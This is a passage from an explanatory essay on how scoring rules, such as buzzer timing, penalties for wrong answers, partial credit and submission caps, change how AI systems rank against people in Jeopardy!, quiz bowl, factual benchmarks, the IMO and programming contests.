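| Grand champion | 85.5 | 91.5% | 78.2 | 7.3 | 71.0 |
| Watson (2010) | 70 | 85% | 59.5 | 10.5 | 49.0 |

Champions and grand champions both get more clues right than Watson and fewer wrong, so no error penalty would put Watson ahead of them on the written test. Watson would beat the average contestant unless the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 2.5 times the reward for a right one.

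Requiring an answer to every clue would not change the ranking much. Ferrucci and colleagues put Watson's accuracy at close to 67% when it had to answer everything. Human contestants must answer Daily Doubles, and average contestants get 64% of them right, champions 75% and grand champions 80.5%, even though Daily Doubles tend to be among the harder clues.

These estimates are for a version of Watson from several months before the one that played on television, and IBM's slide shows further improvement by November 2010. But Watson would have needed to improve a lot to match a grand champion on the last column. If it attempted 70% of the clues, it would have scored 70 even without making a mistake, one point below the champion.

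### Sharing the buzz at random

The written test also removes the competition for clues, which is much of what makes the show a game. A milder change would keep the competition but choose at random among the players who try to buzz. Tesauro and colleagues did not report such a simulation, but their estimates are enough for a rough one.

Suppose Watson, with its 2010 figures, plays two grand champions on 100 clues of equal value, and each player decides independently whether to attempt a clue. Both humans attempt 73% of the clues, exactly one does on 25%, and neither does on 2%. If Watson wins 70% of three-way races, it should win about 82% of two-way ones. The share of clues on which it answers first is then

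0.70 × (0.02 + 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.70) ≈ 0.52.

With random draws, 0.82 becomes 1/2 and 0.70 inside the brackets becomes 1/3, and Watson's share falls to 0.27.

| Who wins a contested buzz | Watson answers first | Watson's score | Each human answers first | Each human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 70% of three-way races | 52 | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| Random draw | 27 | 19 | 36 | 30 |

The scores are right answers minus wrong ones. When a random draw replaces the buzzer, Watson goes from nearly double each human's score to less than two thirds of it, although no contestant's knowledge has changed. If the estimates are right, this reverses the ranking. Watson would need to win about 48% of three-way races to draw level. Even with a champion's figures, attempting 80% of clues at 89% precision, it would still trail 24 to 28 under a random draw.

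The calculation leaves out Daily Doubles, Final Jeopardy and second chances after a wrong answer. It also understates how well Watson used its speed, because it assumes Watson was equally fast on every clue it attempted, when it was fastest on the ones it was most likely to get right.

Watson had another advantage in betting and clue selection, which had little to do with knowing answers. In simulations by Tesauro and colleagues, its win rate was 50% with simple strategies and 70% with its best ones. Much of the gain came from hunting for Daily Doubles. Against simulated grand champions, Watson found 32% of them and won 62% of matches when it worked through the board from left to right. When it chose squares by calculating where Daily Doubles were likely to be, it found 56% and won 71%. Human players can also learn to search for Daily Doubles, and the researchers' analysis of past games suggests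 that most contestants bet far too little.

### Was the interface fair?

Jennings thought the buzzer had decided the match. If the players had written their answers on paper, he told NPR (2011), "a good human jeopardy player could take Watson nearly all the time". The estimates above support his view for top players, though "nearly all the time" may be too strong for a single game. Computerwoche quotes him calling his games "scrupulously fair" but adding that Watson wasn't yet good enough to beat top players without its buzzer edge. Markoff reported that both champions said Watson's speed on the button was not necessarily unfair, and that Rutter said he had beaten it a couple of times. Jennings's claim applies only to the Watson of 2011. In a later interview, reported in Fox News' *'Jeopardy' host Ken Jennings 'deeply skeptical' of AI*, he said that chatbots are very hard to stump with the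 show's clues.

IBM maintained that the design was fair. Ferrucci agreed on NPR that Watson had been faster on the buzzer, but argued that people could anticipate the end of the clue and Watson could not. In a Slate article quoted in Moseman's *What Is Champion?*, Jennings wrote that games between people are "more often won by the fastest thumb than the fastest brain". The show has always rewarded buzzer speed, so it was arguably fair for Watson to benefit from it too.

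The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) disagreed. He thought the contest would have been much closer without buzzers and suggested adding a tenth of a second to Watson's reaction time. A reader of his blog replied that the point had been to win under exactly the show's usual rules. Aaronson answered that the organisers had already made allowances for the machine, such as sending it the clues electronically. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out picture and sound clues, as well as categories that the host had to explain aloud.

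In *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*, the blogger dreeves (2011) accepted that Watson had an advantage in reaction time and the humans had one in timing, but thought it would be quite a coincidence if the two cancelled out. The estimated 70% suggests that they didn't. He proposed treating everyone who buzzed within the first fraction of a second as tied and picking one at random, which is roughly the rule in the second row of the table above.

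### What the records leave out

The broadcast showed Watson's three best answers and its confidence in them, so there is some record of how it would have answered the clues the humans won. There is no such record for Jennings and Rutter, so when Watson won a buzz, viewers could not tell whether the other two knew the answer. Tesauro and colleagues had the same problem with 3,000 old episodes. A player who was beaten to the buzzer looks the same as one who never tried, so their attempt rates are estimates.

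Final Jeopardy is the only place where all three contestants wrote down answers to the same clue. In game 1 both humans named Chicago, while Watson, with 14% confidence, answered Toronto in a category called "U.S. Cities". All three were right in game 2. Two clues are too few to serve as a test. TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings* notes that the producers announced in December 2010 that Watson had passed the show's 50-question qualifying test. Passing puts Watson at the level of people who get on the show, far below Jennings.

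The timing of each press would show whether Rutter ever beat Watson to the buzzer when Watson had an answer ready. He did win some races, but perhaps only when Watson was still computing, as in the category "Actors Who Direct". dreeves raised this possibility and hoped IBM would settle it. If Rutter won only those races, anticipating the light was worth almost nothing against Watson, and IBM's main argument that the match was fair was weaker than it sounded.

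## Quiz bowl and factual tests: what a wrong answer costs

In quiz bowl, a team game popular at American schools and universities, a moderator reads a series of clues, from hard to easy, that all point to one answer. Any player may interrupt with an answer at any point, so an interruption shows how much a team had heard when it risked an answer, and whether the answer was right. On *Jeopardy!*, players must wait for the end of the clue, so winning the buzz reveals little about how soon a player knew the answer.

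In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) used quiz bowl to compare people and language models on *calibration*, the match between confidence and the chance of being right. A perfectly calibrated player is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. In their tournament, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong interruption lost 5. On a question about Van Gogh's self-portraits, OpenAI's GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while the human team waited for easier clues and earned 10.

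If a wrong answer loses half as many points as a right answer earns, it is worth answering an ordinary question when the chance of being right is above one in three. In quiz bowl, a player who waits may still get to answer after hearing more clues. Interrupting with confidence *c* earns 10*c* − 5(1 − *c*) = 15*c* − 5 points on average. If waiting would give the team an even chance of winning the 10 points, interrupting is better only when 15*c* − 5 > 5, so *c* must exceed two thirds. Waiting is worth less against faster opponents, so the threshold falls.

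### What GRACE found

Experienced quiz bowl writers wrote 243 questions using a tool that showed the guess of an older model, GPT-3.5, after each sentence. They tried to keep that guess wrong until the last two sentences. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct) then played 93 matches, 55 of them between people and a model. The researchers determined in advance when each model would buzz by feeding it the question piece by piece until its confidence passed a fixed threshold. They also gave fifteen players an on-screen survey of 35 to 40 questions. After every clue, the players entered a guess and noted whether they would have buzzed. There is no such record of what the humans in the *Jeopardy!* match would have answered.

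Sung and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. For most of a typical question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o guessed more accurately than the bottom three quarters of the human players, but the top quarter did better. Neither model was right half the time until it had seen at least 90% of the clues. When their current guess was right, the human players usually buzzed more than half the time, and the models less than 45%. The models were also typically more likely than people to buzz on a wrong guess. A rule that asked for a guess after every clue and did not penalize errors would put GPT-4 above most of the people. In the matches, however, it made fewer correct buzzes than half the human teams for most of the question.

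That is close to a ranking reversal, but the accuracy figures come from fifteen people working alone, while the buzzes come from teams in a tournament. The researchers also encouraged question writers to use clues that drew a confident wrong guess from GPT-3.5, and they set the buzzing threshold with ordinary questions from a 2023 tournament, so the design probably caused some of the models' overconfidence. GPT-4o is a partial exception, since its ratio of right to wrong buzzes was slightly better than the humans' in every subject. All three models are now several generations old.

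Several players called GPT-4 "too aggressive". One question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", and the human players answered "Alice Walker".

The paper also proposes a calibration score, CalScore. At each clue *t*, let *g* be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, let *c* be its confidence, and let *h* be, roughly, the share of human teams that have already buzzed correctly. CalScore averages (1 − *h*)*gc* over the clues, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1, so lower is better. A wrong guess at 80% confidence counts as −0.8 in the average before any human team has answered correctly, and as −0.32 once 60% of them have. The weighting is meant to penalize errors that people can't yet catch.

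CalScore has a flaw as a measure of calibration. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected contribution is proportional to (2*p* − 1)*c*, which is largest at *c* = 1 whenever *p* is above one half. A model with a 70% chance of being right would therefore score better by claiming certainty than by reporting 70%. Under the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would do best by reporting 70%. The two measures can rank models very differently. When Sung and colleagues read confidence from the probabilities that six models assigned to their own words, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the best Brier score but came fourth on CalScore, where GPT-4o led. They calculated CalScore only for models, so their finding about people is based on the buzzes.

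### Why most tests reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess too readily partly because of how developers test them. On a test that counts only right answers, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

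Part of the problem starts in *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict text. A birthday that appears only once in the training text follows no pattern the model could learn. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know", but on an accuracy-only test that scores no better than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues think that extra tests for made-up answers will not help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing, so they want the main tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in each question.

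*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions didn't mention scoring, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini scores higher if only right answers count, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08. When the instructions promised credit only for right answers and told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from leaving questions blank, not from knowing less.

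The researchers then tested four larger models from four companies. The first two columns below show the same answers scored in two ways. For the third, the question stated the scoring rule. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
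| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 14 |

Rescoring the old answers with a penalty for wrong ones moved Claude Opus 4.5 from last place to second. When the models knew about the penalty before answering, Claude was last again, because the other two had more to gain from withholding their weak answers.

But the models adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by leaving every question blank.

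The most direct support for the argument comes from a simple remedy the researchers tried, in which a model answers only if two separate attempts agree. When the model was not told the scoring rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 but raised its score under the one-point penalty from 43 to 52. A developer choosing by accuracy would reject the remedy. The experiment shows that past tests would favour guessing, but not that they caused it. Anyone can check the arithmetic, which matters because three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose newer model looked worse than its predecessor on plain accuracy.

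### A factual test that subtracts for errors

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test on the same principle for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The test now has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as zero. In its launch note, Artificial Analysis (2025) said that tests with no penalty for wrong answers push models to attempt every question.

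Artificial Analysis reported that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but ranked third on net score, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. At the start of November, different models again led on the two measures. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. These scores are not comparable with April's because Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy for the models.

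For most models, the share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published net score. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the company gives a net score of 54 and a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. If *a* is the percentage right, then *a* − 0.11(100 − *a*) = 54, so *a* is about 59.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
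|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis' March results, when it had the same net score. In the April pair, Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.13 points. In the November pair, the threshold is about 0.54 points.

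A third model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in November, at 4%. That rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis combines accuracy with 100% minus the hallucination rate, giving accuracy twice the weight. By that formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would still beat Claude Fable 5.1, by about 69 to 56.

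### Exams with negative marking

AA-Omniscience ranks only models, but India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, penalizes errors and has a very large human baseline. Candidates sit two three-hour papers worth 360 marks in total. In the second paper of 2026, a wrong choice on a multiple-choice question lost the candidate one mark, while whole-number and passage-based questions had no penalty, according to an expert quoted by India TV (2026). The official results from JEE (Advanced) (2026) list 179,694 candidates who sat both papers, with a top score of 330.

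The Free Press Journal's *AI powered 'ChatGPT' scores negative marks in JEE Advanced exam* reported that an early ChatGPT scored below zero, worse than a blank paper. By 2025, models were scoring alongside the top candidates. A student at IIT Kharagpur gave OpenAI's o3 the 2025 questions one at a time in separate chats, without web search or coding tools. According to NDTV's *IIT Kharagpur Student Trials ChatGPT o3 On JEE Advanced Mock Test*, it scored 327, enough for fourth place in the country, and lost marks only in physics. The Chinese company ByteDance ran its own comparison. Outlook Business reported that its Seed1.6-Thinking and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have made the top ten, while Claude Opus 4 would have come 13th with 314.4 marks and o4-mini 18th with 308.4.

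The penalty probably made little difference to these ranks. o3 lost 33 marks, including marks it failed to earn and any deductions. If a right answer on a penalised question earns at least twice what a wrong one loses, deductions explain no more than a third of the loss, or 11 marks. Without the penalty, o3 would have scored at most 338, and the students around it would have gained marks too. A few ranks could change, since only six marks separated 13th from 18th. Working out the exact ranks would require knowing every leading candidate's errors, because different mixtures of errors and blanks can give the same total. The penalty could hardly affect a comparison with a typical candidate, because removing deductions of a mark or two would not raise anyone from the middle of the field to 300 marks.

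### Choosing the penalty

The main objection to all these rules is that someone has to choose the size of the penalty. AA-Omniscience subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, while the GRACE tournament subtracted half as many. With the tournament's penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would be nearly tied, at 57 and 56, so their order on the published leaderboard depends on the penalty chosen.

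Scoring by accuracy alone still means choosing a penalty, which is zero. That is hard to defend for most uses, because a confident falsehood then scores the same as a blank. The penalty should instead reflect how much harm an error does compared with the benefit of a right answer. Suppose a right answer saves someone five minutes of searching, and a wrong one, once acted on, takes twenty minutes to fix. The penalty should then be 4, and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Claude Fable 5.1 about 40 to −20. If the user can spot an error in half a minute, the penalty is 0.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 wins, 66 to 58.

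The harm done by a wrong answer depends on the question as well as the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. They accept that no test can reproduce all these differences. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty makes a fair test if the question states it, because a good model can adapt to any value, but they concede that real users rarely state one. Doing well on such a test shows that a model can follow a stated penalty, but in ordinary use it must also judge for itself how much an error would matter. A single penalty for a whole test cannot measure that. AA-Omniscience, for instance, deducts the same point for an error in health as for one in the humanities.

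## The Mathematical Olympiad: partial credit, medals and time

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school students from more than 100 countries, a failed proof scores zero, the same as a blank page. Points are hard to earn because the markers judge the whole argument and give little for an incomplete one. Students win gold, silver or bronze medals based on their points, and AI companies have mostly reported their results as medals.

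### How a proof becomes a medal

Each country can send six contestants, who work alone with pen and paper. They have four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. The research group Epoch AI explains that markers give partial credit sparingly. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point.

The markers, called *coordinators*, write a marking scheme for each problem before they see any scripts. They then meet the leader of each national team, who argues the students' case, and the two sides agree on a score. *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a post on Evan Chen's blog vEnhance (2025), describes his work as a coordinator in those years. The scheme for one 2024 problem had eleven items, but only two of them, worth a point each, mattered for almost every script, and most scores were 0, 1 or 7.

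The marking schemes are confidential, so anyone who marks a machine's proof outside the official process has to guess what a partial solution would earn. This hardly matters for a complete proof, which earns 7 points under any scheme.

The medal boundaries depend on how all the contestants did. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the regulation, under which at most half the contestants win medals unless two thirds of the jury agree to more, and golds, silvers and bronzes should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. That gives gold to about one contestant in twelve. Since 2015 the jury has voted using charts that show how many medals each option would produce but not the scores behind them, which makes it harder for members to vote to benefit their own students.

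The gold line therefore moves from year to year. The IMO's *Results* page lists it as 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In 1987 it was 42, so only a perfect score won gold. It was 29 again in 2026, one point more than four complete solutions are worth. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), one British student won gold with 29 by solving four problems and earning one point on another.

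### From 28 points to 42

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then ran for two to three days (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Two mathematicians, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the proofs for Google. One point of partial credit on either unsolved problem would have raised the result to gold. The same 28 points would have won gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021, though the systems might not have scored 28 on those years' problems.

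| Year | System | Points | Time | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | two to three days | two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 4.5 hours a session | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 4.5 hours a session | three former medallists |
| 2025 | ByteDance's system | 30, later 35 | days, then longer | proofs in Lean, checkable by computer |
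| 2026 | Huawei's Celia, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | limit set in advance | IMO organisers |

Google's 2025 model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI did not enter, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and ran its own test on the same problems. OpenAI's model had no internet access or other tools, Scientific American reported, and the company accepted a score only when all three markers agreed on it. Both models earned 7 points on each of the first five problems and nothing on the sixth.

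Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, described the marking of Google's solutions as the first official gold-level grading of an AI system. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) called such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from marking through the contest's full process. Google said in its announcement that the IMO confirmed only that the answers were complete and correct, and did not validate the system that produced them. The dispute matters less because the score did not depend on partial credit. Google and OpenAI also published their proofs, so any competent mathematician could check them.

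ByteDance first reported 30 points, which was a silver-medal score. After more computing, it reported 35.

By 2026 the contest had become too easy to separate the best systems. RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, and the electronics company Huawei both reported 42 points. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a set time. RedNote said that the rules banned any human intervention. Seven of the 666 contestants also scored 42. A machine with full marks ties with those seven and does at least as well as the other 659 on every problem, so no sensible rule based on the six marks could rank any of the 659 above it. The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for four more models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

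### Four readings of 35 points

Most outlets led their reports of the 2025 result with the gold medals, while Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* pointed out that students had still done better. Both descriptions were accurate. Of the 630 contestants, 72 won gold. Forty-six of those had exactly 35 points and 26 had more, including five with full marks. Three of the six British students matched the machines' marks on every problem, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

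| Rule | The machines' result | Contestants ahead of them |
|---|---|---|
| Medal colour | gold | 0 |
| Total points | 35 | 26 |
| Problems fully solved | 5 | 5 |
| Hardest problem fully solved | problem 3 | 6 |

The machines' score of 35 was just enough for gold, the same medal as every human gold medallist. If the jury had set the line one point higher, there would have been 26 golds instead of 72, and the machines would have had silver. The regulation's ratio called for about 53 golds, and 72 is closer to that than 26, so 35 was the natural choice. Still, the machines' medal depended on how the jury treated the large group of contestants tied at 35.

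Counting only complete solutions helps the machines, which solved five of the six problems. The 21 students with 36 to 41 points lose their lead, because none of them solved all six. Those who solved five tie with the machines, and any who solved fewer fall behind, which would reverse their ranking.

The gold is less impressive if systems are judged by the hardest problem they solved. Problem 6 asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that would leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. The programmer Simon Willison noted that six contestants solved it fully and 55 others earned some points. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, which put problem 6 at 50 and the hardest problem the machines solved at 25. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so by this rule Google's silver-medal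 system did better than the 2025 gold-medal systems, although the problems were different each year. No 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the models could match AlphaProof only by solving problem 6. Epoch AI concluded that the gold mostly showed better reliability, since other systems had already solved problems as hard as the first five.

A cutoff based on human scores is also an odd way to measure a machine, because the problems that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, with a rating of 5, but no public model solved it when the benchmark project MathArena tested them. According to vEnhance, problem 3 was the only one that any public model solved consistently. vEnhance thought medal comparisons between people and machines were "more distracting than helpful".

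### Right answers and complete proofs

A few months before the gold medals, models had looked far better at finding answers than at proving them. In the spring of 2025, *MathArena* (2025) tested models on contest problems soon after they came out, to reduce the chance that the answers were in the models' training data. Four of the contests asked only for a final answer. On the three with human results, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92%, 83% and 89%, while the top 1% of entrants scored 84%, 67% and 77%. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the top 1% on all three.

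The fifth contest was the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO. Expert markers wrote a marking scheme meant to resemble the real one, and two of them independently marked each anonymous proof. Every model earned less than 25% of the points.

The marking probably explains a good part of this gap, but the USAMO problems were also harder, and the project reported no human score to compare with the models'. Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO asks for the smallest constant with a certain property, and the answer is 4. A contestant who guessed 4 from a few examples would get full marks on an answer-only test but at most 1 point out of 7 at the olympiad.

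The gap has since closed at this level. Google's Deep Think solved one of the harder USAMO problems by May 2025, and the IMO results followed in July. On the 2026 USAMO, MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 36 out of 42 (86%), according to LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*. Two strong AI models now mark each proof against a scheme written by human experts, and the lower of the two scores counts.

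### The same ability in a different contest

The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, argued in July 2025 that an AI tool has no single level of capability, because what it can do varies enormously with the resources and help it gets, and with how people report the results. He illustrated this by imagining changes to the IMO. The students might get days for each problem instead of hours, or the team leader might rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. They might have calculators and textbooks, or work together. The leader might submit only the best of their solutions, and quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that couldn't win bronze under the normal rules might win gold.

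Several of these changes already applied to AI systems. Google's 2024 systems had days to work and experts to translate the problems. ByteDance's system scored silver, then gold with more computing time. Google's 2025 model had a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general hints in its instructions, which is a smaller departure from contest conditions, since students also study past solutions and get advice from coaches. As for the quiet withdrawal, Epoch AI had warned before the 2025 contest that Google might publish AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive, whereas the IMO publishes every contestant's marks, including zeros.

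In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected most to the way models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only their best solution, which would probably raise human scores too.

The British marks for 2025 give a rough idea of how much pooling attempts can raise a score. Two students won bronze with 22 and 23 points. Taking the better of their marks on each problem gives 7, 7, 3, 7, 7 and 0, a total of 31, which is enough for silver. Doing the same for the whole team of six gives only 35, which three of them had scored alone, because nobody on the team earned any points on problem 6.

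For a machine, the gain depends on whether it can recognise its own good proofs. If it solves a problem on 10% of independent tries, 32 tries will include at least one correct proof 97% of the time. MathArena gave public models 32 tries at each problem on the 2025 IMO. Each model then compared its proofs in pairs over five knockout rounds and submitted the winner. If only one proof is correct and the model prefers it to a flawed one 90% of the time, that proof survives all five rounds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

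According to Epoch AI, the selection helped a lot, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the public models, still solved only one problem completely. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then reported getting the full 35 points from the same model by changing only its *harness*, the software that gives a model its task and passes on its answers. This is close to the effect Tao described, since the model had no further training.

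The companies treat selection as part of the model's own method, not as outside help. On this view, running many attempts is like a student trying several approaches on scrap paper. Luong and Lockhart list "parallel thinking", in which the model explores and combines many possible solutions at once, among the techniques behind Google's result. OpenAI, in the announcement Willison quotes, credits more computing at answer time, along with new training methods. Both models also kept to the contest's hours and submitted one solution per problem, whereas contestants in many programming contests can resubmit after a failure.

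That is a fair defence of the claim that the models can write correct proofs in the time allowed, but a weaker defence of the medal, because a time limit restricts a person's thinking far more than it restricts a machine that can run many attempts at once. Google did not say how many attempts ran in parallel. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

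Computing may matter less now that its cost has fallen so far. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) that a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the 2026 gold line of 29 points in its test. The graders did not know which model had written each proof, and the models had no internet access. Cline warns that small changes, such as a different prompt or an extra retry, can shift the results.

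## Coding contests: attempts, penalties and partial points

In a programming contest, a computer grades each program by running it on hidden test cases, and a contestant whose program fails can usually correct it and submit again. The organisers must therefore decide how many tries to allow, what penalty, if any, a failed try carries, and whether a program that handles only the easier cases gets partial points. AI companies have tested their systems at three leading contests with different rules on these questions.

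### Three sets of rules

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. School students work alone on six problems in two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among *subtasks*, which are versions of the problem with different limits on the input. A correct but slow program might pass the subtasks with small inputs and fail the rest. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask from any submission, so two programs that solve different subtasks both earn points. They can make up to 50 submissions per problem. The IOI awards medals in roughly the same proportions as the IMO.

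At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. A problem counts as solved only if a team's program passes every test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and total time breaks ties. The time for a solved problem is the number of minutes until the judges accept a program, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected try. Rejected tries on a problem the team never solves add no time.

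The contest site AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to its World Tour Finals, which have two divisions. The algorithm division sets problems with exact answers. The heuristic division sets one open-ended problem, such as planning production in a factory, and scores the quality of each solution. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants can resubmit without penalty but must wait five minutes between submissions. After the contest, the judges run only each contestant's last submission on new inputs, so an earlier, better program does not count.

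### IOI 2024: 50 tries or 10,000

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model had ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, the same as the students. It scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. OpenAI also calculated what the model would have scored under other conditions.

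| Submissions per problem | Choice of programs | Points | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | random (average) | 156 | none |
| 50 | the system's own selection | 213 | none |
| 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 | gold |

The gold line was about 360, so lifting the cap on submissions takes the system from no medal to gold and past roughly two fifths of the contestants. The higher score comes from submitting all 10,000 candidate programs that the system had already written for each problem during the contest.

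This is the clearest ranking reversal in the coding contests, provided that a higher cap would not also have helped the students. It would hardly have helped them, because someone writing programs by hand would struggle to use even 50 tries on each of three problems in five hours. The system could not have used 10,000 tries in a real contest either. In 2026 the IOI allowed one submission a minute, so 10,000 submissions to a single problem would take almost a week.

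The uncapped score is the better guide when a company has automatic tests that reliably recognise a correct program, because the company can let the machine write thousands and keep one that passes. If someone has to read and check each program, even the score capped at 50 tries allows more than that person is likely to check.

### Why extra tries help a machine

Suppose each program a model writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a subtask, independently of the others. Fifty programs picked at random will include a correct one about 5% of the time, while 10,000 programs will almost certainly include one. If the chance is 1 in 10, 50 programs will include a correct one 99.5% of the time, and the 50-submission cap makes almost no difference. The cap therefore lowers scores on subtasks that the model solves only rarely. A model that could always recognise a correct program among those it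 had written would need just one submission.

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi chose its 50 submissions. The model wrote programs to generate random test inputs and others to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's limits. The system ran every candidate on 256 of these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function, marked down programs that failed the public examples, and submitted from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask. After solving a subtask, it discarded candidates for harder subtasks that disagreed with the accepted program. Submitting every candidate would have scored 206 points more than choosing at random, and this method gained 57 of those points, or about 28%.

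Selection made a similar difference on Codeforces, a contest site that gives each participant an Elo-style rating. In OpenAI's simulated contests, o1-ioi rated 1807, ahead of 93% of competitors. Discarding programs that failed the public examples raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214, ahead of 98%.

A human contestant usually submits one program, reads the verdict and looks for the mistake, so each try builds on the last. o1-ioi made some use of the verdicts, but it wrote its candidate programs in bulk. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 wrote even more. According to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), it wrote more than a million programs per problem to choose ten submissions, and performed better than 85% of Codeforces participants.

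### Later results under the cap

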